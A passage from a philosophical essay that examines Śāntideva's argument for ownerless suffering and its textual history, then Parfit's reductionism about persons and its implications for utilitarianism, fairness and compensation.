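He then says that my suffering doesn't hurt anyone else's body, but I find it hard to bear because I love myself, and the same is true of you and your suffering (92–93). He concludes that I should relieve other people's suffering because it is suffering, like mine, and help them because they are sentient beings, like me (94). He also asks "what is so special about me" if others love happiness and dread pain as much as I do (95–96).

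An opponent replies that other people's suffering doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva answers that the suffering of the opponent's future body doesn't hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. Śāntideva calls the thought "that is me then" a fantasy, because one being dies and a different one is born (97–98).

Prajñākaramati, whose Sanskrit commentary on the poem survives, took the future body to be the body one will have in the next life, perhaps in a hell. On that reading, the reply works only against people who believe in rebirth. Lele (2015), in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva’s Ethics*, prefers an explanation from the *Training Anthology*, Śāntideva's other major work. Śāntideva writes there that the body is a different one at every moment, so the child no longer exists by the time there is an adolescent. On this reading, even someone who brushes their teeth to prevent cavities is protecting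 a different person.

The opponent now says that each person should deal with their own suffering. Śāntideva points out that a pain in the foot isn't the hand's pain, yet the hand protects the foot (99). The opponent explains this as a habit of thinking in terms of "I", which he admits is mistaken. Śāntideva replies that we should give up what is mistaken as far as we can (100).

He then says that a series, like a queue, and a collection, like an army, are unreal. Nobody exists who has the suffering, so it can't belong to anyone (101). All sufferings are therefore "ownerless", and we should remove them simply because they are suffering (102). If someone asks why we should remove suffering at all, he answers that nobody disputes that we should. If we should remove any suffering, we should remove all of it, and if not, I shouldn't remove mine either (103).

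Śāntideva's comparison with the hand doesn't help him much. Priest and colleagues point out that hands and feet belong to one working organism, whereas different people seem to have separate interests. Schmithausen, in *Nichtselbst, Leerheit und altruistische Ethik im Bodhicaryāvatāra*, adds that the mind, not the hand, treats the body as one thing. No such mind is in charge of the world, so a bodhisattva, who is only one part of the world, must deliberately imagine it as one body. Also, when I pull a thorn out of my foot, I am the person in pain.

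### What the oldest version leaves out

The oldest known version of the poem has only about 700 verses. It survives in Tibetan manuscripts from Dunhuang, in north-western China, and names its author as Akṣayamati. It lacks nearly all of verses 100 to 113, including the claim that suffering has no owner.

According to Priest and colleagues, verses 90 to 99, apart from the opening lines, originally belonged to a chapter on effort. A reviser moved them to the chapter on meditation and wrote most of what now follows them. Without the additions, verse 114 comes directly after verse 99 and the argument continues smoothly. The hand protects the foot because both are parts of one body, and we should likewise protect other beings because they are parts of one world.

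Only the first half of verse 101 has a counterpart in the older version, which the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101* prints in translation. There, the poet compares a collection and a continuum to a rosary, a stream and a forest, and adds that confused people think beings have individual identities, but he draws no conclusion about who owns suffering.

The older poet therefore asks readers to identify with others because others are like them, whereas the reviser tells readers that they have no self that could identify with anyone. Priest and colleagues doubt that these two ideas are compatible. They also doubt that one man held both, because many of the additions interrupt the poem or make its arguments harder to follow. Goodman thinks it more likely that Śāntideva revised his own work. Scholars use the name Śāntideva for whoever wrote the longer version.

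A reader can therefore reject the claim that suffering has no owner and still accept the older argument that other people's suffering is like one's own. The reviser may have thought the older argument was not enough, since an egoist can agree that your pain is exactly like his and still object that it is not his.

Hardly any Buddhist before the reviser had argued this way. Schmithausen observes that early Buddhist texts base ethics on treating others as you would want them to treat you, which assumes that there are selves and others. Those texts use the teaching of no-self to loosen attachments. He knows of only one passage that is even remotely similar, an exercise in which people who hate an enemy reflect that nobody really insults or is insulted. Lele compares Śāntideva with Candrakīrti, who also criticised the thought of "I" and "mine", but mainly to warn kings against pride.

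### The argument in steps

With its unstated assumptions added, the argument of verses 101 to 103 looks like this:

1. Series and collections are not ultimately real, because they are only names for their members.
2. A person is a series of mental events and a collection of bodily parts.
3. So no person is ultimately real, and no suffering ultimately belongs to anyone.
4. Only something ultimately real can justify treating one suffering differently from another.
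5. So the fact that a suffering is mine can't justify putting it first.
6. We should remove at least some suffering, simply because it is suffering.
7. So we should remove all suffering, and I have no reason to put my own first.

Śāntideva's argument needs the fourth premise, though he does not state it. The first three steps show only that ownership is conventional, and conventional facts often give people reasons. Money exists by convention, yet an employee has reason to care whose account her salary goes into. The last step also assumes that ownership is the only difference between my suffering and yours that could matter.

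### A meditation, a metaphysical argument or a challenge

Some scholars doubt that Śāntideva meant to prove anything. On what Priest and colleagues call the meditation reading, the verses are an exercise in which readers imagine others as themselves, or suffering as ownerless, until they care more about other people. The verses begin with an instruction to meditate, and the rest of the chapter is full of meditation topics. The reviser also added meditational terms when he moved the verses, and he kept the formal debates with rival schools for the next chapter, on wisdom. But the older verses were not originally in the meditation chapter, and Buddhists often meditate by going over an argument.

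Prajñākaramati read the verses as an argument and analysed them as a logician would, checking whether each reason was established and whether it proved what it was meant to. His explanation of verse 101 gives the Abhidharma reading, on which only momentary elements are ultimately real. A queue of ants, he says, is nothing apart from ants walking one behind another, and an army is nothing apart from its elephants, horses and foot soldiers. He says the Buddhas coined the word "series" only to refer to many moments at once. Moments of suffering, by contrast, are elements, and they are unbearable by nature. On this reading, suffering is real and the boundaries between people are not, so we should care about suffering without regard to those boundaries.

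The main difficulty for this reading is that Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that the elements are no more real than persons are. Abhidharma writers also usually said that compassion is for sentient beings, not for moments of pain that belong to no one.

Gyaltsab, a Tibetan commentator who died in 1432, avoided this difficulty. On his account, which Priest and colleagues call the rationality reading, the argument doesn't depend on any list of real elements. Suffering is bad, so it gives us a reason to remove it. My own suffering would give me a special reason only if I were special in some way that matters, but all beings want happiness and don't want to suffer. Gyaltsab also defends the comparison with the future. A young man who refused to guard against poverty in old age because he is not poor today would be making an arbitrary distinction between times. Ignoring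 suffering because it is someone else's is equally arbitrary.

Gyaltsab accepts that people exist conventionally and have sufferings. He thinks verse 101 denies only that anyone is an *independent* owner of suffering. Priest and colleagues object that his first step assumes what he wants to prove. Suffering is always somebody's, so "suffering is bad" has to mean that anyone's suffering is bad, and a person who accepts this already has a reason to relieve everyone's suffering. An egoist would say only that each person's suffering is bad for that person.

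The history of the text may explain why no single reading fits every verse. Gyaltsab's reading fits the older verses, where the poet keeps asking what is special about himself. Prajñākaramati's fits verses 101 and 102, which the reviser largely wrote. Either argument could also serve as a meditation.

### The link to my own future

Even if no future pain is mine in the ultimate sense, some future pains are more closely connected to me than others. Priest and colleagues give the example of a hangover. If I drink too much tonight, the person whose body and mind continue mine will wake up with the headache, and you won't. They think this causal link is what justifies prudence, and no such link connects me to you.

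Prajñākaramati imagined an opponent who protects only what belongs to his own life and body, because he thinks a life is a single series and a body a single collection. Prajñākaramati answered that series and collections are only names. But the opponent can drop the word "series" and point instead to the causal links, which Abhidharma philosophers accept and which Vasubandhu used to explain memory without a self.

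Goodman raises a similar difficulty. People have special reasons to help their friends and families, so a person might have an even stronger reason to help his own future self. Goodman replies on Śāntideva's behalf that there is no real relation of personal identity to support such a reason. He thinks understanding this gives us reason to see altruism as rational and egoism as untenable. This reply works against an egoist who appeals to a soul, but not against one who appeals only to memory, character and causation, because that egoist never claimed that identity was anything more.

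To answer him, Śāntideva needs something like the Extreme Claim, that nobody has a special reason to care about their own future. Parfit found this claim defensible but unproven.

Later Tibetan teachers tried to fill the gap. The Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103* includes a commentary by the nineteenth-century scholar Minyak Kunzang Sönam, who compares a life to a river. A fool thinks the river in front of him is the one that carried off his clothes last year, but that water has gone. If someone replies that a future mind belongs to *his* stream, he could equally learn to think of other beings as "my sentient beings". But my link to my own future doesn't depend on how I think of it. If I drink too much tonight, I will have a hangover tomorrow whether or not I think of tomorrow's mind as mine.

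Minyak Kunzang Sönam's other comparison, which explains some lines from the *Training Anthology*, is more helpful. People call one mountain "this side" and another "the far side", but anyone who crosses the valley will swap the two names. In the same way, no suffering is "mine" or "someone else's" in itself. This makes it hard to believe that a pain is *worse* because it is mine. But just as the near mountain is easier for me to reach, I can do more about my own pains, so I may still have reason to attend to them first.

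*Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011) discusses a suggestion by Barbra Clayton, a scholar of Śāntideva, that the verses work like an argument against discrimination. People who treat similar cases differently have to name a relevant difference. Once they give up the idea of a self, "but this one is me" refers only to a convention. The comparison helps to show what Śāntideva was asking for, but critics of racial discrimination can usually explain why skin colour is irrelevant. Śāntideva would likewise have to explain why it is irrelevant that one future sufferer will have my memories and habits and another will not.

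### If persons are conventional, so is pain

If Śāntideva can ignore persons because they are only conventional, then a follower of Madhyamaka could ignore suffering for the same reason. Priest and colleagues add that people act as conventional agents in a conventional world, so there is no reason to treat conventional distinctions as irrelevant to what they do.

Mark Siderits thinks Śāntideva was arguing from premises he did not finally accept. On this reading, he was addressing Buddhists who believed in real elements but didn't feel bound to save everyone, and he wanted to show that their own philosophy required them to. Buddhists call this kind of teaching skilful means, and Harris agrees that this reading is the best explanation if the verses are an argument. The reading also fits the order of the poem. Lele notes that in the earlier chapters Śāntideva uses arguments any Buddhist could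 accept, and that he introduces the distinctive arguments of Madhyamaka only in the ninth.

This clears Śāntideva of contradicting himself, but the argument then works only for people who accept the Abhidharma list of elements, so followers of Madhyamaka still need their own argument. Some Tibetan commentators gave one. In the fourteenth century, Sazang Mati said that, although there is ultimately no self, everyone tries to get rid of suffering at the conventional level, even the materialist Cārvākas. He concluded that since your suffering is like mine, I should get rid of yours too.

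But at the conventional level, you and I are two different people. Paul Williams (1998) used this point against Śāntideva in *Altruism and Reality*. In a passage that Harris quotes, he says that if there is any difference at all between me and Archibald, "I can still put myself first." He concluded that the argument could work only if Śāntideva denied that people exist, even by convention. He thought this denial would destroy the bodhisattva's path, since nobody would exist to follow it or to be saved.

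Harris thinks it unfair to attribute this denial to Śāntideva, because he gives people advice throughout the poem. Śāntideva could accept that Archibald and I are different people but say that this difference is merely conventional and so doesn't make it reasonable to favour one of us. This claim is the fourth premise, and Paul Williams was right that the teaching of no-self doesn't establish it.

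Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, replied that Paul Williams had wrongly assumed that a conventional person must be a separate individual. Harris reports Wetlesen's view that Śāntideva wanted readers to count other people's selves as parts of their own, but finds little sign of this in verses 101 to 103. Wetlesen's reading does fit the older poem, which ends this train of thought by comparing the world to one body. But someone who doesn't already regard the world as one body would need a reason to do so.

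### Pain that nobody has

Paul Williams also argued that a pain without a subject makes no sense. Priest and colleagues make a similar argument on behalf of Madhyamaka, saying that suffering cannot exist on its own. In *The Reality of Altruism* (2000), Siderits defended Śāntideva against this objection too. Vasubandhu's earlier comparison of pain to blossom had not settled whether pain needs a subject.

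Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a subject is. If it is a soul or some other lasting self, the critic is assuming what Buddhists deny. If it is something within experience, like Zahavi's minimal self, the critic may well be right that every pain has a subject. But Śāntideva could accept this and still make his case. If, as Galen Strawson thinks, a subject lasts only a few seconds, the subject reading this sentence will not feel tomorrow's toothache, any more than it will feel someone else's. Śāntideva would then be exaggerating when he calls suffering ownerless, but the egoist would still lack an owner who has both today's experiences and tomorrow's pain.

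The objection is stronger if it means that a pain can exist only as part of a mind. A toothache makes someone wince, lose track of a conversation and long for the pain to stop. An event that did none of these things might not be a pain. If so, Abhidharma theory is wrong to treat pain as a simple element that has its nature independently of other things. A Buddhist can still describe the mind as a stream of events with no self in it, but must now distinguish one stream from another, since my toothache interrupts my conversation and not yours. The egoist can then ask again why he shouldn't favour his own stream.

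Harris considers the related idea that an ownerless pain might not be bad. Some runners relish an exhaustion that most people would hate, so perhaps pain becomes suffering only when someone takes it as a misfortune. Harris answers that this is hard to believe about root-canal work without an anaesthetic, and harder still about a moment of deep depression. He seems right, since people in severe pain don't have to think of themselves as lasting through time to find it awful.

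### Relieving all suffering or none

In the last of the fourteen verses, Śāntideva says that we should remove all suffering or none, and an opponent could choose none. If nobody has a life that can go badly, perhaps suffering doesn't matter. In that case, the teaching of no-self would support indifference to everyone, including oneself.

Siderits thinks this would be absurd. According to Harris, Siderits argues that if pain is ultimately real and persons are not, pain must be impersonal. Either this impersonal pain is bad or no pain is ultimately bad. The second option can't be true, so pain is bad regardless of whose it is. Siderits then adds the idea behind his flossing example, that thinking of oneself as a lasting person is only a way to reduce pain, and concludes that we have no reason to put our own pain first.

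Paul Williams replied that no Buddhist would call belief in a lasting person a way to reduce pain, because Buddhists regard that belief as the cause of suffering. Harris defends Siderits by arguing that suffering is caused by mistaking a stream of events for a self, and that someone who uses the word "person" only for convenience need not make that mistake.

Harris's own objection is that Śāntideva faces a dilemma. If conventional persons matter, because suffering is bad for the people who have it, then I may put my future self first, since he is conventionally me. If they don't matter, it is unclear why anyone should prevent future suffering, their own or anybody else's. Śāntideva appeals to ordinary opinion when he says everyone agrees that suffering should be removed, but ordinary opinion also allows people to favour themselves to some extent. He uses the teaching of no-self to reject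 only the second opinion, although both may depend on the belief that people persist over time.

To test this, Harris imagines a world that contains only flashes of suffering, none connected with any other mental event. He has no sense of whether anyone ought to prevent them. If we connect the flashes into minds like ours, the question becomes easier to answer, but the connections also give each mind a reason to look after its own future.

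Harris seems right that Śāntideva needs an independent reason to think ownerless suffering is bad, but this part of his dilemma is less serious than the other. When a stranger's baby screams in pain, people want the pain to stop because of what the baby is going through at that moment, and they don't seem to assume that the baby has a lasting self. Anyone who became convinced that there are no selves could still react the same way. Many people would also prefer an empty world to one with moments of agony, even if nobody in it lasted more than a second.

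Lele offers another defence, comparing Śāntideva's appeal to agreement with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's remark that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Lele reads the remark as an appeal to what the listener already wants, rather than as a proof. Śāntideva didn't expect anyone to be sincerely indifferent to suffering, so he argued only against the many people who try to prevent just their own. This is a sensible tactic, but those people are exactly the ones who can appeal to their links with their own futures.

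Even if the argument shows that we should remove all suffering, it doesn't yet show that *I* should do it. Schmithausen notes that early Buddhist ethics mostly required people to leave others in peace, for example by not killing them, while Śāntideva asked them to give active help. Someone could agree that a stranger's pain is as bad as his own and still think his only duty is not to cause it.

John Pettit tried to defend Śāntideva's conclusion with a different argument. According to Harris, Pettit thought that Śāntideva's real target was the feeling of "I" that becomes strong when someone insults us, and that getting rid of this feeling would also get rid of selfishness. Harris replies that this would make us able to care equally about everyone but wouldn't give us a reason to, since a person who no longer cared specially about himself might stop caring altogether.

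Some Buddhists would answer that people are compassionate by nature, so removing the obstacle is enough. Harris doubts that Madhyamaka philosophers could say this, because they deny that anything has a fixed nature. Schmithausen likewise asks whether insight into no-self produces compassion or only releases compassion already developed in another way.

Harris thinks none of the reconstructions he examines succeeds, and that an argument based only on no-self and ordinary moral opinions would probably fail too. He leaves room for arguments with other premises, such as the joy of helping people or gratitude to those who once looked after us.

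### A challenge to egoists and a way of training

The fourteen verses do not prove that everyone should be impartial, because they rest on two undefended assumptions. One is that only ultimately real differences can justify favouring anyone. The other is that the links between my present and my future don't matter. If both are true and suffering is bad in itself, it seems hard to reject the conclusion that I should not put my own suffering first.

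Śāntideva does show that the egoist must justify his special concern for his own future pain. Saying that the pain will be mine only repeats the claim in question. I have to say what connects me to the pain and why that connection should count. The usual answers, such as plans, friendships and memories, hardly apply to a pain in old age that comes after all of these have gone, so the difference between that pain and a stranger's looks very small. It doesn't follow that I should care about the stranger, since I could instead stop caring about my old age, but it is hard to defend strong concern for my own pain and none for the stranger's.

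The verses avoid most of the objections if they are read as training. Harris points out that Śāntideva tells readers in the ninth chapter to change their point of view as needed. An opponent asks who is working for whom if there are no beings. Śāntideva admits that the idea of a task rests on a delusion, but says that people should keep it to relieve suffering. If the delusion also strengthens the sense of "I", they should meditate on no-self. He gives similar advice about anger. Readers can calm down by reflecting that an enemy's actions result from causes, and if they start to wonder who is calming whom, they can return to the ordinary view.

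Śāntideva also suggests an exercise that doesn't require anyone to believe in ownerless suffering. He says people think of their own bodies as "me" only out of habit, so with practice they could learn to think of others as "me" too. Switching between the two levels of truth whenever it helped would be cheating in an argument, but in an exercise it is no worse than leaning to one side of a boat and then the other to keep it upright.

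Harris thinks this training is for people who have already decided to help everyone, which would leave a convinced egoist with no reason to start. But Śāntideva gives the egoist a reason in verse 129 of the same chapter. He says that all people who suffer do so because they want happiness for themselves, and all who are happy are so because they want it for others. Goodman points out that if this were true, the moral choice would nearly always also be the self-interested one. Śāntideva's claim surely isn't true of everyone, since children who get cancer don't bring it on themselves by being selfish. The weaker claim that people who think less about themselves tend to be happier could be true, and it would give an egoist a selfish reason to try the exercises.

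## Trading one person's burdens for another's benefits

Anyone who wants as little suffering as possible, no matter whose it is, will sometimes have to let one person suffer so that others suffer less. Utilitarians accept this. They think we ought to bring about the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, and that it doesn't matter in itself who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Many people find this intolerable when the burden is heavy. They think it would be wrong to torture one man to make a million others slightly happier, even if the million small gains added up to more than his pain.

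In the best-known account of what goes wrong here, the American philosopher John Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", a line that Parfit quotes. I can sensibly put up with a painful treatment now to avoid worse pain next year, because I both bear the burden and get the benefit. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, where one person may bear the burden and another get the benefit. Philosophers use the term "the separateness of persons" for the fact that utilitarians supposedly overlook, which is that each of us has a separate life to lead.

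Rawls thought many utilitarians accept trading one person's burdens for another's benefits because they ask what an impartial observer would prefer, and picture this observer as living the lives of everyone affected. Someone who imagines living all these lives will naturally trade gains in one against losses in another. The philosopher David Gauthier wrote more bluntly that to maximise for mankind "is to suppose that mankind is a super-person".

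### Loosening persons instead of merging them

Parfit agreed that mankind is not a super-person and that people live different lives. But he pointed out that some utilitarians imagine themselves as none of the people affected, so Rawls's explanation doesn't fit them. He suggested that their view might rest on the "partial disintegration" of persons rather than on merging them. If the parts of a life are less closely bound together than most of us think, it may matter less whether two experiences belong to one life or to two.

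Gauthier's utilitarian thinks mankind has the deep unity that people usually ascribe to a person, while Parfit's thinks a person has only the looser unity that people usually ascribe to a nation. Suppose we can help only one of two nations, and we would relieve more suffering in the one that had the easier past few centuries. Most of us would help that nation, because we don't think it's worth having more suffering just to even out their histories. Parfit thought a reductionist might choose the same way between two people, one of whom had suffered more in the past.

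This account of why people became utilitarians has a large gap, as Parfit admitted. Sidgwick, one of the greatest utilitarians, rejected Hume's view of persons and called the distinction between individuals "real, and fundamental". Even so, reductionism could support utilitarianism for people who accept both.

Gauthier's charge assumes that we may aim for the greatest total within a life only because it is one life. Parfit's utilitarian denies this. A doctor with an unconscious patient rightly chooses the operation that causes the least suffering overall, even if all of it comes in a single period. The utilitarian says this choice is right simply because less suffering is better than more, which is equally true when the suffering falls in different lives. Parfit thought this reply more plausible for reductionists, since they think the unity of a life involves less than non-reductionists believe.

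### A child's hardship

Parfit tested these ideas on the choice of whether to impose some hardship on a child. The hardship will bring a greater benefit either to the same child as an adult or to someone else, such as a younger brother. The child is too young to take comfort in the thought of the benefit. Most people think it matters who gets the benefit. If the child does, the hardship may be justified and at least isn't unfair. But it seems unfair to make one child suffer for another. A utilitarian thinks only the size of the benefit matters.

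Reductionism weakens the usual view, because the tie between the child and the adult is then less deep, and few direct psychological links may survive adolescence. But a reductionist could respond in two ways:

- Fairness could gain *scope*. If the child is related to the adult somewhat as to another person, it may be unfair to burden the child even for the adult's sake. Principles about how to share out benefits and burdens would then apply within a life as well as between lives.
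- Fairness could lose *weight*. If the difference between one life and another is less deep than we thought, it may matter less in every case who gets what.

Giving fairness wider scope takes us further from utilitarianism, while giving it less weight takes us closer. Both changes can occur together, but if fairness has no weight, its scope makes no difference. Parfit first set out the argument in his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*, where he judged that reductionism supports the loss of weight more strongly than the gain in scope. In *Reasons and Persons* he said only that the overall effect might be utilitarian. He never claimed that reductionism entails utilitarianism, and he thought it implausible, even for a reductionist, to give fairness no weight.

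One objection is that even if the parts of my life are less closely unified, I am no more connected to anyone else, so the boundaries between people remain as deep as before. Parfit replied that the separateness of persons is just the fact that we are not the same person, so if being the same person is a less deep fact, their separateness is too. He compared the boundaries between lives to those between countries rather than to the lines between the black and white squares of a chessboard.

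This argument is neat but seems too quick. Even on a reductionist view, I have many psychological links to myself last week and none to a stranger. That difference is just as large after we stop believing in souls, and someone who already thought it important has no reason to think it less important.

### Compensation and outweighing

People who object to burdening one person to benefit others often say that nothing compensates the victim. Parfit quoted the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who wrote that the happiness of a million "somehow fails utterly to compensate" for the torture of one. Parfit agreed that benefits to strangers don't compensate a person for a burden, though benefits to people they love may.

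He argued that this leaves open whether benefits to others can morally outweigh a person's burden. One burden *outweighs* another morally if we ought to relieve it even if that means leaving the other unrelieved. A person can be compensated for a burden only by a benefit to himself, at least when no loved ones are involved, but benefits to others can outweigh it. An ambulance crew that can reach either one injured man or five others may be right to go to the five, though their survival does not compensate the man left behind. Utilitarians can therefore admit that the victim is not compensated and still say that the benefits to others outweigh his burden.

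Parfit was right to separate the two ideas, and people who believe in souls can separate them too. But the ambulance is an easy case for utilitarians, because the crew only fails to help the one man. Someone can accept that choice and still think it wrong to injure a healthy man so that five others live, and the lack of compensation may be part of the reason. Parfit's distinction shows that lack of compensation isn't enough to settle whether such a trade is wrong, but it doesn't show that such trades are right.

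Parfit thought that reductionism helps the utilitarian here by making compensation less important. Hardly anyone thinks benefits should be spread evenly over the days of the week for the sake of evenness. If a person is only a series of connected events, he suggested, asking who receives a benefit may come to seem more like asking which day it falls on.

### Moments as the units of fairness

Parfit then considered a more radical argument, that without a further fact compensation over time is impossible even within a single life. He returned to the case in which surgeons divide him into Lefty and Righty. Suppose a believer in the further fact thinks he will be Righty. Before the operation he enjoyed years of luxury, and afterwards Lefty and Righty each get less than a fair share. Righty can't complain, because he has already had more than his share, but Lefty can, because he never enjoyed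 the luxury, though he seems to remember it. Since psychological continuity with someone who once lived well doesn't make up for Lefty's poverty, the believer may conclude that only the further fact could make compensation possible. If he then learns there is no such fact, he can conclude that a benefit at one time never compensates anyone for a burden at another.

Compensation would still be possible within a single moment. A climber whose face hurts in a freezing wind may find that the view from the summit makes up for it, since she feels the pain and the pleasure at the same time. But pleasure next week would not make up for the pain now, so fairness would have to apply to people's states at each moment rather than to their whole lives.

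The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already suggested something similar. In a footnote that Parfit quotes, he said that criteria of personal identity only "determine the size of the units" to which principles of fairness apply. He thought Parfit was wrong to claim that reductionism could also reduce the weight of those principles. Parfit replied that when our view of the facts changes, it is often reasonable to give a principle a different weight, and that Nagel would have to show why it couldn't be reasonable here.

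An invented example shows what smaller units would change. Two people each live through two moments, with happiness above zero and suffering below it.

| Life | First moment | Second moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A doctor can either raise A's first moment from −10 to −9 or raise both of B's moments to 0. A utilitarian would help B, because that adds two units instead of one. Someone who wants fairness between whole lives has no reason to favour A, since the two lives have the same total. But if moments are the units, the worst-off unit is A's −10, and its claim to help comes first. A's later happiness doesn't weaken the claim, because it comes at another time and so can't compensate. (Priority for the worst moment favours A only in the sense of sending help there. Someone choosing which of these lives to bring about would, for the same reason,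 choose B's.)

Whom the doctor should help depends on how much priority the worst moment gets. If that priority is absolute, the doctor should help A, however little the treatment achieves. If each unit of relief at the worst moment counts for three units elsewhere, the doctor should help A, by 3 to 2. If it counts for one and a half, the doctor should help B.

Parfit noticed that fairness between moments would "roughly coincide" with negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering takes priority over promoting happiness. The worst moments are those of agony or despair, so they would come first. Money would matter less as a measure of who is badly off, because a rich man in agony is worse off at that moment than a poor man with a mild headache. The American philosopher Larry Temkin suggested to Parfit that someone who rejects compensation over time should also reject it at a single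 time. The climber's pleasure in the view would then do nothing to offset her pain, and the most intense pains themselves would take priority.

Parfit made the link with negative utilitarianism himself; the footnote by Nagel that he quotes doesn't mention it. He did not become a negative utilitarian. He thought it plausible to give relief of suffering more weight than ordinary utilitarians do, but not absolute priority "or even far greater weight". He thought fairness became less plausible as the units it applied to shrank, and the philosopher Wachsberg held that it has no force at all at the scale of moments. Parfit had been more dismissive in his 1973 essay, where he asked why it should matter in itself that two people's experiences happen at the same time.

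He also took up a point made by the philosopher Vinit Haksar. People usually think suffering is especially bad when the same person endures it for a long time. But if a life is not unified deeply enough for happiness to compensate for suffering, as when A's +8 is supposed to make up for the −10, it is also not unified deeply enough to make prolonged suffering worse for that reason. Prolonged pain would still be worse in practice, because people find pain harder to bear when they expect it to last.

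Reductionism therefore doesn't decide whether happiness can offset suffering. A reductionist who rejects compensation over time can still take the ordinary utilitarian view that a person's happiness outweighs most of their suffering, because whether happiness outweighs suffering doesn't depend on who experiences either. Someone who believes in souls can say that no amount of later happiness makes up for torture, even for the same soul. A view about persons supports giving priority to suffering only when combined with a further claim about value, either that fairness still matters between moments or that suffering is worse than an equal amount of happiness is good. Śāntideva's appeal to ownerless suffering also needs such a claim.

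### Whether compensation needs a further fact

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, argues that Parfit's conclusion about compensation doesn't follow from the case of Lefty. The case suggests that Lefty isn't compensated because he is not the person who enjoyed the luxury. This supports the claim that compensation requires identity, whatever identity consists in. Identity is present in ordinary lives, so ordinary people can still be compensated.

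Parfit came to hold his conclusion more firmly. Adams reports that by 1986 Parfit doubted that anyone could reasonably claim that, without a further fact, a benefit at one time can compensate for a burden at another. His new example was the replica on Mars from the Branch-Line Case, who is psychologically continuous with Parfit but is not Parfit. Adams again answers that saying the replica is owed nothing because he is someone else doesn't commit us to any theory about why he is someone else.

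Adams turns two of Parfit's own ideas against him. Parfit thought that having a psychologically continuous successor is about as good as surviving. If so, it is hard to see why a benefit to that successor shouldn't compensate me for what I go through now. Parfit also compared persons to nations. Hardly anyone thinks that a nation is more than its people and their relations, yet courts and governments treat nations and other institutions as able to receive compensation.

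The first of these points is strong, but the comparison with nations could support the opposite conclusion. When one country pays another for damage it did a century ago, the payment does nothing for the people who suffered, because they are dead. If my childhood self is related to me as those dead citizens are to their country, then my present happiness may compensate the person without making anything better for the child who was in pain. A reductionist who cares mainly about experiences could accept Adams's use of the word "compensation" and still doubt that such compensation justifies much.

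Adams replies, as Wolf did, that most of what we care about can't be found in single experiences. He treats his own life as a project, as his parents did before him, and this lets him marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin a book that will take twenty years. This makes whole lives a sensible unit for sharing out education, income and opportunities. They are less clearly the right unit for pain, because an hour of agony is bad whether or not it belongs to any project.

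### Accepting Parfit on identity but not on morality

Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, grants that Relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival, but denies that this changes anything in ethics. Unlike Johnston's minimalists, Steuwer thinks that facts about what persons are could bear on ethics, but that the facts Parfit cites don't.

Much of the argument depends on which part of Relation R is important. Steuwer thinks it is continuity, not connectedness. Connectedness weakens between childhood and adulthood, which made it tempting to treat the child and the adult like two people, but continuity runs unbroken through nearly all of an ordinary life. Suppose you learn that you will develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone will then torture you. You will have lost many memories and plans but will still be continuous with the person you are now. Steuwer can't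 see why this should horrify you any less than the prospect of being tortured in good health.

Like Velleman, Steuwer distinguishes wanting to avoid such losses from ceasing to care about oneself if they happen. Parents badly want their children to be happy and successful, but they don't stop loving the ones who aren't. People also seek out changes that weaken connectedness. A young woman from a working-class family may know that university will change her outlook, and it would be strange for her to discount its benefits because they will go to someone less like her.

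Parfit remarked that other people seemed closer to him once he stopped believing that personal identity involves a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Steuwer observes that the links that matter most are first-personal, such as remembering an experience from the inside or carrying out one's own intention. No two people share these links, barring telepathy or a divided brain, so each life remains united and separate from every other.

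Parfit might still say that a person matters less because a person is nothing more than physical and mental events. Steuwer's counterexample is the *Mona Lisa*, which consists of pigments and oil on a poplar panel. These materials are worth little, but their arrangement makes the painting precious. The economist and philosopher John Broome argues that the relations within a life add no such value, because a world with one person would be no better or worse than a world where two unconnected people each lived half of that person's life. Steuwer replies that people value completing projects and fulfilling desires, which takes time and so requires the parts of a life to be related.

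These replies are stronger against widening the scope of fairness than against giving fairness less weight. If continuity is what matters, it is fair to ask a child to study for the sake of the adult, and benefits need not be shared out between a person's twenties and sixties. But Steuwer treats continuity as all-or-nothing, although it depends on Parfit's threshold of half the usual number of links from each day to the next. It seems odd that a later benefit could compensate for a burden if the weakest day in the chain had just over half the usual links, but not if it had just under half. Real lives rarely come near that threshold, which is probably enough for Steuwer's purposes. The reply to Broome, like Adams's argument, explains the value of achievements better than it explains why next month's pleasure should make up for today's pain.

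### Principles that each person could accept

Many opponents of utilitarianism ground ethics in what people could agree on. Rawls did this by asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know who in society they would be. Parfit conceded in 1973 that reductionism does not weaken this kind of argument.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a stricter version, called contractualism, in which an act is right if it accords with principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle by citing the total burden it would place on them over their life, but people may not combine their burdens into a group objection. The strongest individual objection therefore counts most, so mild headaches for a million people can't outweigh one person's agony.

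Suikkanen argues in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that this theory conflicts with reductionism. Suppose an operation will divide a patient into two people. Under Principle P, the patient would bear a burden of 5 units in each of two periods before the operation, and each of the two resulting people would bear 5 units in each of two periods after it. Another person, Ann, would bear 1 unit in each of the four periods. Under Principle Q, Ann would bear 5 units in each period, while the patient and the two resulting people would bear only 1. Which principle the theory supports depends on who the patient turns out to be.

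| The patient survives as | Strongest objection to P | Strongest objection to Q | Principle that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither person | 10 | 20 | P |
| One of them | 20 | 20 | Q, on the next strongest objection |
| Both of them | 30 | 20 | Q |

Scanlon's theory would make right and wrong depend on who the patient will be, a question Parfit thinks has no answer.

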